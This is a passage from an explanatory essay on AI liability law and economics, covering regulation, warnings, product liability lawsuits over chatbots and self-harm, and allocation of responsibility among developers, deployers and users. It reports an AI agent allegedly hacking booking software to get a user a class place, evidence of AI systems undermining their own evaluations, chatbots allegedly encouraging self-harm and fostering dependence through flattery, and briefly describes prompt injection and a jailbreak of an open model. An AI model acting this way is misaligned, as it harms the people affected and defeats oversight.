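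| Part that only the regulator knows | Best standard if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | None |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

If the hidden part is $20,000, firms underestimate the danger and a fairly strict standard corrects their mistake. If it is $0, they already take more care than they need to, so a standard doesn't help. In this example, standards alone cost more than liability alone, even though the regulator knows something that the firms don't.

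The regulator could try telling the firms about the danger, but Shavell assumes that some information is too complex or technical to pass on, and with AI there may also be reasons to keep it secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, suggests that government AI safety institutes could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and use classified data to shape their tests. Developers might never see that data. If an intelligence agency knew that a particular group was trying to grow a pathogen, it might want a stricter standard for biology models but be unable to explain why.

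### Who knows more about AI risks today

On most other matters, developers know more than regulators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and watch for emerging risks, and about how well their precautions work. The gap is widest for systems that a company uses only inside its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how EU rules, California's and New York's laws and a proposed federal law treat such systems. It concludes that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

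California's law requires companies to give the state confidential summaries of risk, but not the test data behind them. The federal bill would let officials demand a company's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI development, and warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

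Access alone would not make regulators as well informed as developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only a handful of well-funded organisations have the expertise and computing power to test the most capable models rigorously from outside. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies have inside knowledge but a conflict of interest when they report on themselves, while independent assessors are more credible but often lack access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, which is one way to combine access with independence.

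Developers don't fully understand the risks either. In 2025, several strengthened their safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had crossed the companies' own danger thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points to evidence that AI systems can undermine their own evaluations, so a test may not reveal what a model is concealing. Making a company publish its results would not solve that problem. Even accurate results are hard to convert into a level of risk. A developer may know its model's exact score on a biology test without knowing the probability or the size of the harm, both of which Shavell's formula requires.

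When nobody knows these numbers, neither a firm nor a regulator can work out the right amount of care. A liable firm has a reason to investigate, because it will pay for dangers it misses, but only up to its stake. Developers of the most capable models therefore have too little reason to act on their better information, and regulators, who do have a reason to act, don't know enough. Giving regulators more information would help more here than in a market with thousands of different firms, because only a few developers build the most capable models and, in Shavell's model, a single standard works better the more alike the firms are.

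The case for liability is stronger for most everyday uses of AI, provided that victims can find out who harmed them and the firm can pay. A hospital, a shop and a delivery company can each judge what might go wrong on their own premises far better than a national regulator could. Their circumstances also vary so much that one standard would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### A checklist for each class of victim

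The ratio in the table, h/(q · min(h, y)), is how many times more likely an accident is under strict liability than it should be. Trying several estimates for each figure is useful because small changes in the chance of suit can matter more than large changes in the firm's wealth.

| Question | User harm | Third-party harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Usually the firm. A regulator that collects complaints may notice a pattern sooner than any single user. | Usually the deployer, which knows where and how it uses the system. | The developer about the model, the state about some attackers, and perhaps nobody about the probability. |
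| Could the firm pay? | Add up the losses if one fault affected every user at once. | Consider the worst plausible accident and the poorest firm that could cause it. | Not in full, by definition. Compare the total loss from one cause with everything the owners could lose. |
| Would anyone sue? | Check whether the loss exceeds the cost of a claim, and whether users could sue together. | Check whether victims would know that an AI system harmed them, and whose it was. | Check whether anyone could trace the disaster to one model. Assuming that victims would certainly sue gives the most favourable ratio. |
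| What would each system cost to run? | Inspecting every product may cost more than handling a few claims. | Inspection is cheaper where many firms use similar machines, such as delivery robots. | Inspecting a few developers costs little compared with the expected harm. |
| When is liability alone probably enough? | When users can judge the risk and switch to a competitor, or when the ratio is close to 1. | When the ratio is close to 1. | Never under strict liability. Under negligence, perhaps, if the harm is less than about 2.7 times what the developer could lose and courts can identify the right level of care. |

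## Harms to users: prices, warnings and product liability

How strongly the fear of losing customers pushes a firm to be careful depends on what those customers know about the risk. In his 2005 survey, Shavell compares customers who can see how risky each firm's product is, customers who know only the average risk, and customers who misjudge even the average.

Suppose an AI service costs $20 a year per user to run. Each year, one user in 5,000 suffers a harm worth $50,000, for instance by following dangerous medical advice. If the firm spends $1 more per user on testing, the rate falls to one in 50,000. Expected harm per user drops from $10 to $1, so the extra $1 prevents $9 of harm. The total cost to society per user, including harm, falls from $30 to $22. Shavell assumes strong competition, so the price equals the firm's costs, including any damages it expects to pay.

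### What firms do when customers know more or less

If customers can see each firm's risk, careful firms attract them even without liability. For example, if a careless firm charges $20 with an expected harm of $10, and a careful firm charges $21 with an expected harm of $1, customers compare totals of $30 and $22 and choose the careful firm. Liability only changes who bears the remaining $1 of expected harm.

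If customers know only the average harm, a firm that spends the extra dollar can't convince anyone that its service is safer. It can't charge for the improvement, so no firm takes the precaution. Customers expect $10 of harm and buy only if the service is worth $30 to them, and each buyer's total cost is $8 higher than it would be with the precaution. Either liability rule fixes this, because a firm without the precaution would expect to owe $10 per user.

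If customers believe the average risk is a tenth of its true size, firms without liability again take no precaution, and customers think the service costs them $21 in total when it really costs $30. Someone who values it at $25 buys it and loses $5 on average. A negligence rule makes firms take the precaution, but customers still count only 10 cents of the remaining $1 of risk, so someone who values the service at $21.50 buys it even though it really costs $22. Strict liability puts the whole $22 into the price, so customers don't need to know anything about the risk.

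| What customers know | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's risk | Firm takes the precaution and charges $21; true cost $22 | Same | Firm takes the precaution and charges $22; true cost $22 |
| Only the average risk | Firm skips the precaution and charges $20; true cost $30 | Firm takes the precaution and charges $21; true cost $22 | Firm takes the precaution and charges $22; true cost $22 |
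| A tenth of the average risk | Same as above, but customers think it costs $21 | Same as above, but customers think it costs $21.10 | Same as above, and customers see the true cost |

Customers who underestimate the risk can still reward careful firms if they can compare them. In the example, they need to count only a ninth of the true risk for the $9 reduction to look worth the extra $1. A reliable ranking of AI services by safety could therefore do more to get firms to take care than an accurate idea of how dangerous they all are.

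### What warnings and warranties add

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every firm's chatbot, so customers learn at most the average risk from it. In Shavell's model, firms whose customers know only the average risk still don't spend the extra dollar on safety. A published comparison of how often each chatbot gives dangerous advice would give firms a reason to spend it.

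Warnings can also prompt users to take precautions. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that invents academic sources. An experienced researcher can check the sources with some effort. If the firm paid for every such mistake, the researcher would have less reason to check, which is why courts often reduce or refuse damages to careless victims.

Many people ask a chatbot because they cannot check the answer themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. A notice telling such users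 to check important information helps only if they then see a doctor.

A firm can also offer a warranty, a promise to pay if the product causes harm. In the example, a service with a full warranty would cost $22. Customers who know the average risk expect a service without one to cost them $30, so they choose the warranty, which gives the firm a reason to take the precaution even without liability law. Customers who count only a tenth of the risk think the service without a warranty costs them $21, so they turn the warranty down. They would have to count at least a fifth of the true risk for the warranty to look worthwhile, so voluntary warranties fail where customers most underestimate the danger.

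### Whether warnings change behaviour

In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the licence agreement. A risk that a firm mentions only in that agreement has almost no effect on what customers will pay.

Short labels are easier to notice, but people who notice them may not respond any differently. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans a policy argument and told some of them that an AI model had written it. Nearly all of those told this believed it, yet the argument persuaded them about as much as it did people who saw no label. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) gave 400 people difficult reasoning and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. Disclaimers and similar measures reduced excessive reliance on the model, but they generally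 did not make people better at judging when to trust it. A blanket disclaimer can make users ignore good advice as well as bad.

Firms also have some reason to drop warnings, because warnings can make a product less pleasant to use. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) tested successive generations of AI models on medical questions. About 26% of the answers from 2022 models included a medical disclaimer, compared with about 1% from 2025 models. Better models may need fewer warnings, but users still ask them the same kinds of questions, and a rare mistake is harder to spot among good answers.

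For companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, the usual proposal is a regular reminder that the chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that most users already know this, and that reminding an isolated person of it could add to their distress. They did not test this in a trial. The experiments on labels and disclaimers measured opinions and test answers, not injuries, so they are weak evidence about suicide or addiction, but they do give reason to doubt that a notice alone would prevent either.

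### When warnings and contract terms are enough

Warnings and contract terms can provide most of the protection users need when they understand the risk, can easily act on the warning and could switch to a safer competitor. An accounting firm that buys a program for drafting tax returns meets these conditions. It can test the program on last year's returns, have a person review the results and negotiate over who pays for errors.

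A child does not meet the first condition. A parent might meet it for the child, but only if the parent knows about the conversations. An adult who never opens the terms cannot compare what different firms promise.

Emotional dependence is different, because the user may fully understand the risk and still be unable to leave. A firm may also earn more by encouraging dependence. If the precaution in the example were to interrupt very long conversations, it might cost the firm $5 per user, made up of $1 to run it and $4 in lost revenue because people would spend less time on the service. If every injured user sued under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm $9 in damages, so the firm would take it. If only half sued, it would save $4.50, and the firm would not. The precaution would still be worth taking if the extra hours did users no good, because the lost revenue would then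 be no loss to society.

### The dispute over product liability

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2010) questioned whether it is worth its cost for many widely sold products. They argued that firms already have reason to make such products safe because they fear losing customers and must obey safety regulations. They cited studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found little sign that more liability had improved safety. Victims often have their own insurance, so liability adds less compensation than it seems to. It also raises prices to cover pain-and-suffering damages, so customers are forced to pay in advance for a kind of insurance they seldom choose to buy. Polinsky and Shavell weighed these limited benefits against the large legal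 costs.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought a handful of studies fell far short of justifying immunity for manufacturers. They also objected to judging the law only by accidents prevented and money paid out, because it sets standards for how manufacturers must treat people and lets an injured person hold the manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that they had defended scepticism about product liability, not its abolition everywhere.

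The economic part of this dispute depends on how likely the market is to fail and how much a precaution achieves. In the example, strict liability costs firms $1 per user in damages, and lawyers and courts cost about another $1 if legal costs match what victims receive, as several estimates suggest. Liability wastes that second dollar if competition would have produced the precaution anyway, but otherwise it saves $8 for the same $1 in legal costs. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the market would fail is more than one in eight.

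The answer changes if the extra dollar only cuts the risk from one in 5,000 to one in 6,000. It would then prevent $1.67 of harm, a net gain of 67 cents. But payouts to injured users would still average $8.33 per user, and the legal costs would be about as large. Strict liability would then cost far more than it saved, even if the market were certain to fail. A negligence rule could still be worthwhile if victims rarely sued careful firms.

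Polinsky and Shavell's argument fits cars better than chatbots. Car buyers can look up crash ratings, and regulators have set detailed safety standards for decades. Chatbot users have little comparable information, and American safety regulation of chatbots is recent and patchy. Lawsuits can also produce information that buyers need, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents showing what a firm knew. If regulation and independent testing improve, the case for liability will weaken.

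### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Most of the best-known lawsuits by users concern suicide and mental illness. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let her proceed with claims of defective design and failure to warn. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

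In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him in how to do it. He had started using it as a study aid seven months before his death in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes' summary of the complaint. His parents are suing under both strict liability and negligence. As of Mondaq's 2026 account, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

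In February 2026, a California court consolidated *Raine* and eleven other cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The motion to consolidate them discussed eight of the cases, five of which concern deaths, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). An age limit could have protected at most two of the five people who died.

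More suits followed in October 2026, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A safeguard that looks for talk of self-harm might not have been triggered by such words.

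These plaintiffs also have to prove causation. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, a rule that Shavell shows can eliminate a firm's incentive to prevent harm. If 100 people would have killed themselves anyway and a fault in a chatbot adds 20 deaths, the chance that the fault caused any particular death is one in six. Without other evidence about each person, the firm would pay for none of the 20 deaths. Chat records can help provide that evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote to each person and when, which is one reason these cases are stronger than many claims about pollution and cancer.

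State governments have meanwhile sued OpenAI over what it told the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight attorneys general allege mainly that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. In terms of the example, they accuse the firm of making customers underestimate the risk. A state can bring such a claim even if no injured user sues, and it need not prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

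### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability traditionally applies to goods, and courts have not agreed on how to treat software. In the Florida case, the judge treated Character.AI's app as a product insofar as the mother's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The settlement left that distinction untested. In 2023, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, but let families sue the companies for negligence.

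Calling an AI system a product rather than a service makes less economic difference than it seems to. Since 1998, the American Law Institute's influential guidance has recommended that courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to negligence. Only manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the intended design, clearly attract strict liability. But the label can affect what a plaintiff must prove. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A family suing a service provider for negligence has to prove that the company was careless, although the company holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and tested the model.

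AI companies also have defences that car makers lack. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to treat them as speech at that early stage. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, is poorly suited to a chatbot that composes its own replies.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable, and that the liability rule should vary with the application and the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault, partly because consumers' cognitive biases mean that bearing the losses would do little to make them careful. His argument is strongest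 where customers most underestimate the risk, and weaker for business customers who test what they buy.

### Laws written for users

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would set product liability rules for AI by statute. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover damages from the deployer instead, which would give deployers a reason to avoid developers with few assets. The federal government, state governments, individuals and classes of users could all sue.

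The bill would also make terms unenforceable if they waived users' rights or unreasonably limited liability for harm from an AI system. This would protect customers who accept the terms without reading them. But it would also apply to contracts between developers and businesses that deploy their systems, where accepting limited liability in return for a lower price may be sensible. The effect would depend largely on which limits courts considered unreasonable.

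New York and California have passed narrower laws for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

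The procedures and restrictions suit children and dependent users better than the reminders do, because they don't rely on the user's judgement. California also lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, which makes it worthwhile to sue over harms that would otherwise be too small. Neither law would have covered every case in court. A definition written for companion chatbots may not cover someone who starts using a general-purpose chatbot for homework and only later confides in it.

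The European Union has legislated more broadly. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older products. The directive counts software as a product, including software that runs on the provider's own servers, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Victims don't have to prove fault, but they must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the firm refuses. Firms cannot contract out of this liability.

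The EU's Product Liability Directive covers medically recognised harm to mental health, but not purely financial loss. A user whose chatbot worsened a diagnosed depression might have a claim, while one who lost $3,000 through bad tax advice would not. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims of other AI harms, but withdrew it in 2025. Sarel had criticised the proposals for treating harms from defective AI separately from other harms caused by AI. That division remains, and national law governs the other harms.

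### The case for leaving more to contract

Dean Ball thinks American lawmakers should rely more on contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he argues that software grew quickly partly because its makers could disclaim liability, and that juries award large sums to a lucky few. He suggests that AI systems acting for each side could negotiate terms to suit the risk, so a developer might accept much more liability for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits, but legislators would set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models' reliability and security. He doesn't expect this to work for catastrophes.

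Shavell's analysis of warranties supports Ball for customers who understand the average risk. A hospital with lawyers can refuse bad terms, and a developer that promises to pay for errors has reason to prevent them. A teenager signing up for a free chatbot can't negotiate like that, and someone who underestimates the risk would tell even an AI negotiator to buy too little protection. Consumers would therefore have to rely mostly on Ball's minimum terms. A rule that no consumer contract may disclaim responsibility for serious injury, for example, would be a simpler version of the AI LEAD Act's ban on waivers.

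A reader who replied to Ball on Hyperdimensional was "basically fine with contract law handling harms to users" but objected that contracts can't settle what a developer owes to third parties.

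## Harms to third parties: which liability rule, and who should pay

Shavell starts his analysis of accidents with injurers and victims who are strangers, because then only the law can make a firm take the victim's losses into account.

### What the price leaves out

Suppose each robot delivery costs a firm $5. One delivery in 10,000 injures a pedestrian, causing $20,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $2 per delivery. A better sensor would add 50 cents to the cost of each delivery and cut the injury rate to one in 40,000, reducing expected harm to 50 cents. Competition keeps the price equal to the firm's costs. Customers order 1,000 deliveries a day at $5, and each 50-cent increase in the price reduces orders by 100. The most any customer would pay is $10.

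| Rule | Sensor | Price | Deliveries a day | Customers' gain | Harm that victims bear | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Basic | $5.00 | 1,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Negligence | Better | $5.50 | 900 | $2,025 | $450 | $1,575 |
| Strict liability | Better | $6.00 | 800 | $1,600 | None, after damages | $1,600 |

Without liability, a firm that bought the better sensor would lose its customers to cheaper rivals. Negligence and strict liability both make every firm buy it, because a firm without it would expect to owe $2 per delivery. But under negligence, the price covers the sensor and not the remaining 50 cents of harm, so a hundred customers a day order deliveries they value at less than the true cost of $6. Strict liability adds the 50 cents to the price, and those customers stop ordering.

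Most of the improvement comes from the sensor. Moving from no liability to negligence gains $1,075 a day, and moving from negligence to strict liability adds only $25. The second gain rises with the square of the harm that remains after reasonable care, so if that harm were $2 per delivery instead of 50 cents, strict liability would beat negligence by $400 a day.

Legal costs could easily exceed $25. Under strict liability, firms would pay victims $400 a day, and lawyers and courts might cost another $400. If courts applied the negligence standard perfectly, careful firms would owe nothing and hardly anyone would sue them. Limiting the number of deliveries is therefore a weak reason for strict liability when care already removes most of the danger.

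A stronger reason for strict liability is that courts cannot assess every kind of care. Suppose another 25 cents of software testing per delivery would cut the remaining harm from 50 cents to 10. A court can check whether a robot has a sensor, but it may be unable to tell how much testing was enough. A firm that pays for the testing therefore gets nothing in return under negligence, while under strict liability it spends 25 cents to save 40 cents in damages. With strict liability, the price falls to $5.85, and the town's net gain rises to about $1,722 a day, $147 more than under negligence. Damages fall to $83 a day, so if legal costs are about the same, strict liability is now worth having.

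The choice between the two rules depends on how much useful care a court would fail to recognise and how much harm would remain despite the care it can recognise.

### Victims who can also take care

Third parties can sometimes protect themselves, for example by installing security updates and keeping backups. Like users who could check a chatbot's answers, they have less reason to do so if the firm always compensates them. Shavell shows that a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims recover nothing, restores their incentive. But the court must then decide how much care the victim should have taken, which makes strict liability less simple.

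No liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentive to limit their activity. Under negligence, careful firms aren't liable for the harm they cause, so they run too many robots. Under strict liability, careful victims recover all their losses, so they have too little reason to avoid places where robots are common. Shavell notes that both sides would have the right incentives if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses. Fines work roughly like this, though they leave victims to rely on their own insurance.

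### Strict liability or negligence for AI

Like the software testing in the example, much of the care that goes into an AI model would be hard for a court to judge. According to an essay published by LawAI, courts are likely to consider only whether companies used established safety practices. They are unlikely to ask whether a company should have built a system with those abilities at all, which is a question about the activity level. Only strict liability would make firms pay for the harm caused by the decision to build such a system.

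Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems, like people, make imperfect decisions, so wider use inevitably brings accidents. Some will happen even when developers are careful, and under a negligence rule the injured third parties bear the cost of those.

In American law, strict liability applies to an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable, highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, according to the American Law Institute's guidance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares developing the most capable AI models to such activities in a model bill on catastrophic harm. Few companies can afford to train these models, so training them is not in common use, but people disagree about whether the risk that remains after reasonable care is high enough. The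 case for strict liability is much weaker for everyday AI agents, because millions of people use them.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, although there is no agreed standard of reasonable practice. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

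A panel that the research organisation RAND convened in October 2024 was similarly divided about American accident law. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises the views of the panel members, who included a lawyer and an insurance executive. They thought courts could start from existing principles, such as the duty of care and contributory negligence, and adapt them to AI harms case by case. But they also expected some judges to lack the expertise to evaluate complex systems, and state courts to reach conflicting decisions. These are the impressions of a few practitioners, not findings from a study of cases.

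Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but change it in two ways. First, victims could claim for financial or emotional injury alone, which courts usually hesitate to compensate, when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, for instance by defrauding someone. Second, victims in such cases could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would remove much of the practical difference between negligence and strict liability, because developers would often have to explain themselves or pay, though they would still not pay for harm they could show was unavoidable.

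### Arguments against strict liability

Strict liability can drive useful products off the market because a firm must pay for all the harm it causes but isn't paid for all the benefits it creates. Suppose an AI tool for finding security flaws costs $10 per use to provide, and customers value it at $15. Each use also gives outsiders $30 of free protection and does $20 of expected harm that no reasonable care could prevent. Society gains $15 from each use. If the firm charges $15 and takes reasonable care, it makes $5 per use under negligence and keeps selling the tool. Under strict liability it would lose $15 per use and withdraw it. This is the strongest argument that liability chills innovation, but it applies only where the benefits to outsiders are large. A government could also keep strict liability and subsidise the tool.

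Applying strict liability only to AI can push customers towards a more dangerous alternative. Suppose that, after reasonable care, a van delivery costs $5.70 and carries 80 cents of expected harm, while a robot delivery costs $5.50 and carries 50 cents. If negligence applies to both, neither price includes the harm, and customers choose robots. If strict liability applies only to robots, their price rises to $6. Customers then switch to vans, which cost $6.50 with the harm included, and more pedestrians are hurt. Logue's proposal to make firms pay for all physical injuries from AI has this problem wherever AI replaces more dangerous human work. A legislature can avoid it by applying the same rule to both, whether strict liability or negligence.

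Liability is also harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and many earn nothing from each use with which to pay damages. A developer liable for everything others do with its model might never release it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defence and make the technology more transparent. It also reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

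A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it also has reason to take more care before release than a company that keeps the model on its own computers and can correct mistakes later. A court that considered only testing in a negligence case might overlook this difference. The Future of Life Institute (2026) would therefore include open-weight releases in its strict liability rule for catastrophes. The case for making the business that runs or modifies the model pay first is stronger for smaller harms, since that business can still change how the model behaves.

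Opponents also object that strict liability punishes firms for harms they could not have foreseen. A firm cannot guard against a danger nobody has imagined, so in the short term, making it pay only compensates the victim. But liability also affects whether firms look for unknown dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits may deter developers from investigating risks. A negligence rule adds to this fear because a firm that finds a problem can no longer call it unforeseeable. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it looked, so it gains little by staying ignorant.

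### Developer, deployer or user

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking software and gave him another customer's place, Axios reports. The man, the company that built the agent, the company behind the model and the fitness studio could each have done something to prevent this.

One traditional answer is that whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest avoider", should pay. Shavell traces the idea to Calabresi and points out that it assumes one party could prevent the accident alone. If several parties can each reduce the risk a little, they should all take some care, but making only one liable would give the others no legal reason to.

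| Party | Precautions it can take cheaply | When it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing the model, training it to refuse certain actions, monitoring for faults | When the same fault would have appeared with many deployers |
| Deployer | Limiting what the agent can reach, requiring a person to approve risky steps | When the harm came from how or where it used the system |
| User | Giving clear instructions, stopping an agent that misbehaves | When the user intended the harm or could easily have foreseen it |
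| Victim | Installing updates, keeping backups | When an ordinary precaution would have prevented the loss |

The man who wanted a fitness class could hardly have foreseen a hack, so in his case the developer or deployer should pay. Pearson (2026) would protect all end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them to judge. That seems right for most people, but too broad if it covers a trader who lets an agent operate freely in a market. Dean Ball, who would leave more to contracts, also asks in Hyperdimensional whether users should bear risks such as prompt injection, in which hidden text on a website or in a message gives an agent new instructions.

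The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill on product liability for AI, counts people who use a system for their own purposes as deployers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The bill would let deployers ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). An ordinary user who neither changed nor misused the system would probably face little risk of liability under the bill.

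### What contracts can change

Developers and deployers can move the cost of an accident between themselves by contract. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to an outsider. The developer could cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $1,000 per deployer, which would prevent $8,000 of expected harm. If the deployer alone is liable and can afford the damages, it will be willing to pay the developer $1,000 or more for the improvement, so it matters little which of them the law makes liable first.

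If the deployer has only $100,000, the improvement is worth just $800 to it, so neither side pays for it. Joint and several liability would correct this by letting a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party, leaving the parties to divide it among themselves. The developer would owe the $900,000 that the deployer could not pay, so the improvement would be worth $7,200 to the developer.

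The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. Its second model bill would void such terms and spread liability along the supply chain. Joint liability already solves much of the problem, because a contract cannot take away the victim's claim, and a nearly bankrupt deployer's promise to repay the developer is worth little. Letting businesses bargain over the rest allows them to assign a risk to whoever can control it. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 combines joint and several liability with a ban on unreasonable waivers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

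Joint liability also has drawbacks. A developer whose mistake contributed very little to the harm might have to pay almost all the damages if the deployer is insolvent. Developers could respond to this risk by refusing to supply small companies or by requiring them to hold insurance. A legislature could limit joint liability to parties whose carelessness or defective product contributed substantially to the harm.

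Liability is harder to apply when a supply chain crosses borders. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, victims can probably sue the local firm, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes them anything. Joint liability would help the victims only if a court could enforce its judgment abroad.

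### Misuse and causation

Someone who uses an AI system to commit a crime should pay for the harm, but victims often cannot find the criminal or collect from them. According to 葉, an executive from the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that an AI model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 logins. A statement to senators published by LawAI argues that existing law will not do enough to deter such misuse.

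In data breach cases, courts have usually held the company whose defences failed responsible. Members of the RAND panel expected lawsuits to shift towards AI developers whose systems help attackers, and they thought developers would have to do more to prevent foreseeable misuse. However, making developers pay for all misuse would include harm that would have happened without their models.

Suppose criminals use a model in 200 break-ins a year, each costing the victim $100,000, and 120 of these would have succeeded without it. The model adds 80 break-ins, or $8 million of harm. A developer liable for every break-in would pay $20 million. If nobody can tell which break-ins depended on the model, each has a 40% chance of being one of the 80. Victims must usually prove that the developer more likely than not caused their loss, so the developer would pay nothing. If it instead paid 40% of every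 loss, it would pay $8 million, the harm the model added, and would have the right incentive to improve its safeguards.

The 40% is hard to estimate. Logs can show whether a model found the weakness itself or only tidied up an email, and experts can test whether other tools would have done as well. If the estimate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 90%, proportional damages would be little better than a guess, and a rule that required specific safeguards and made firms without them pay would be more reliable.

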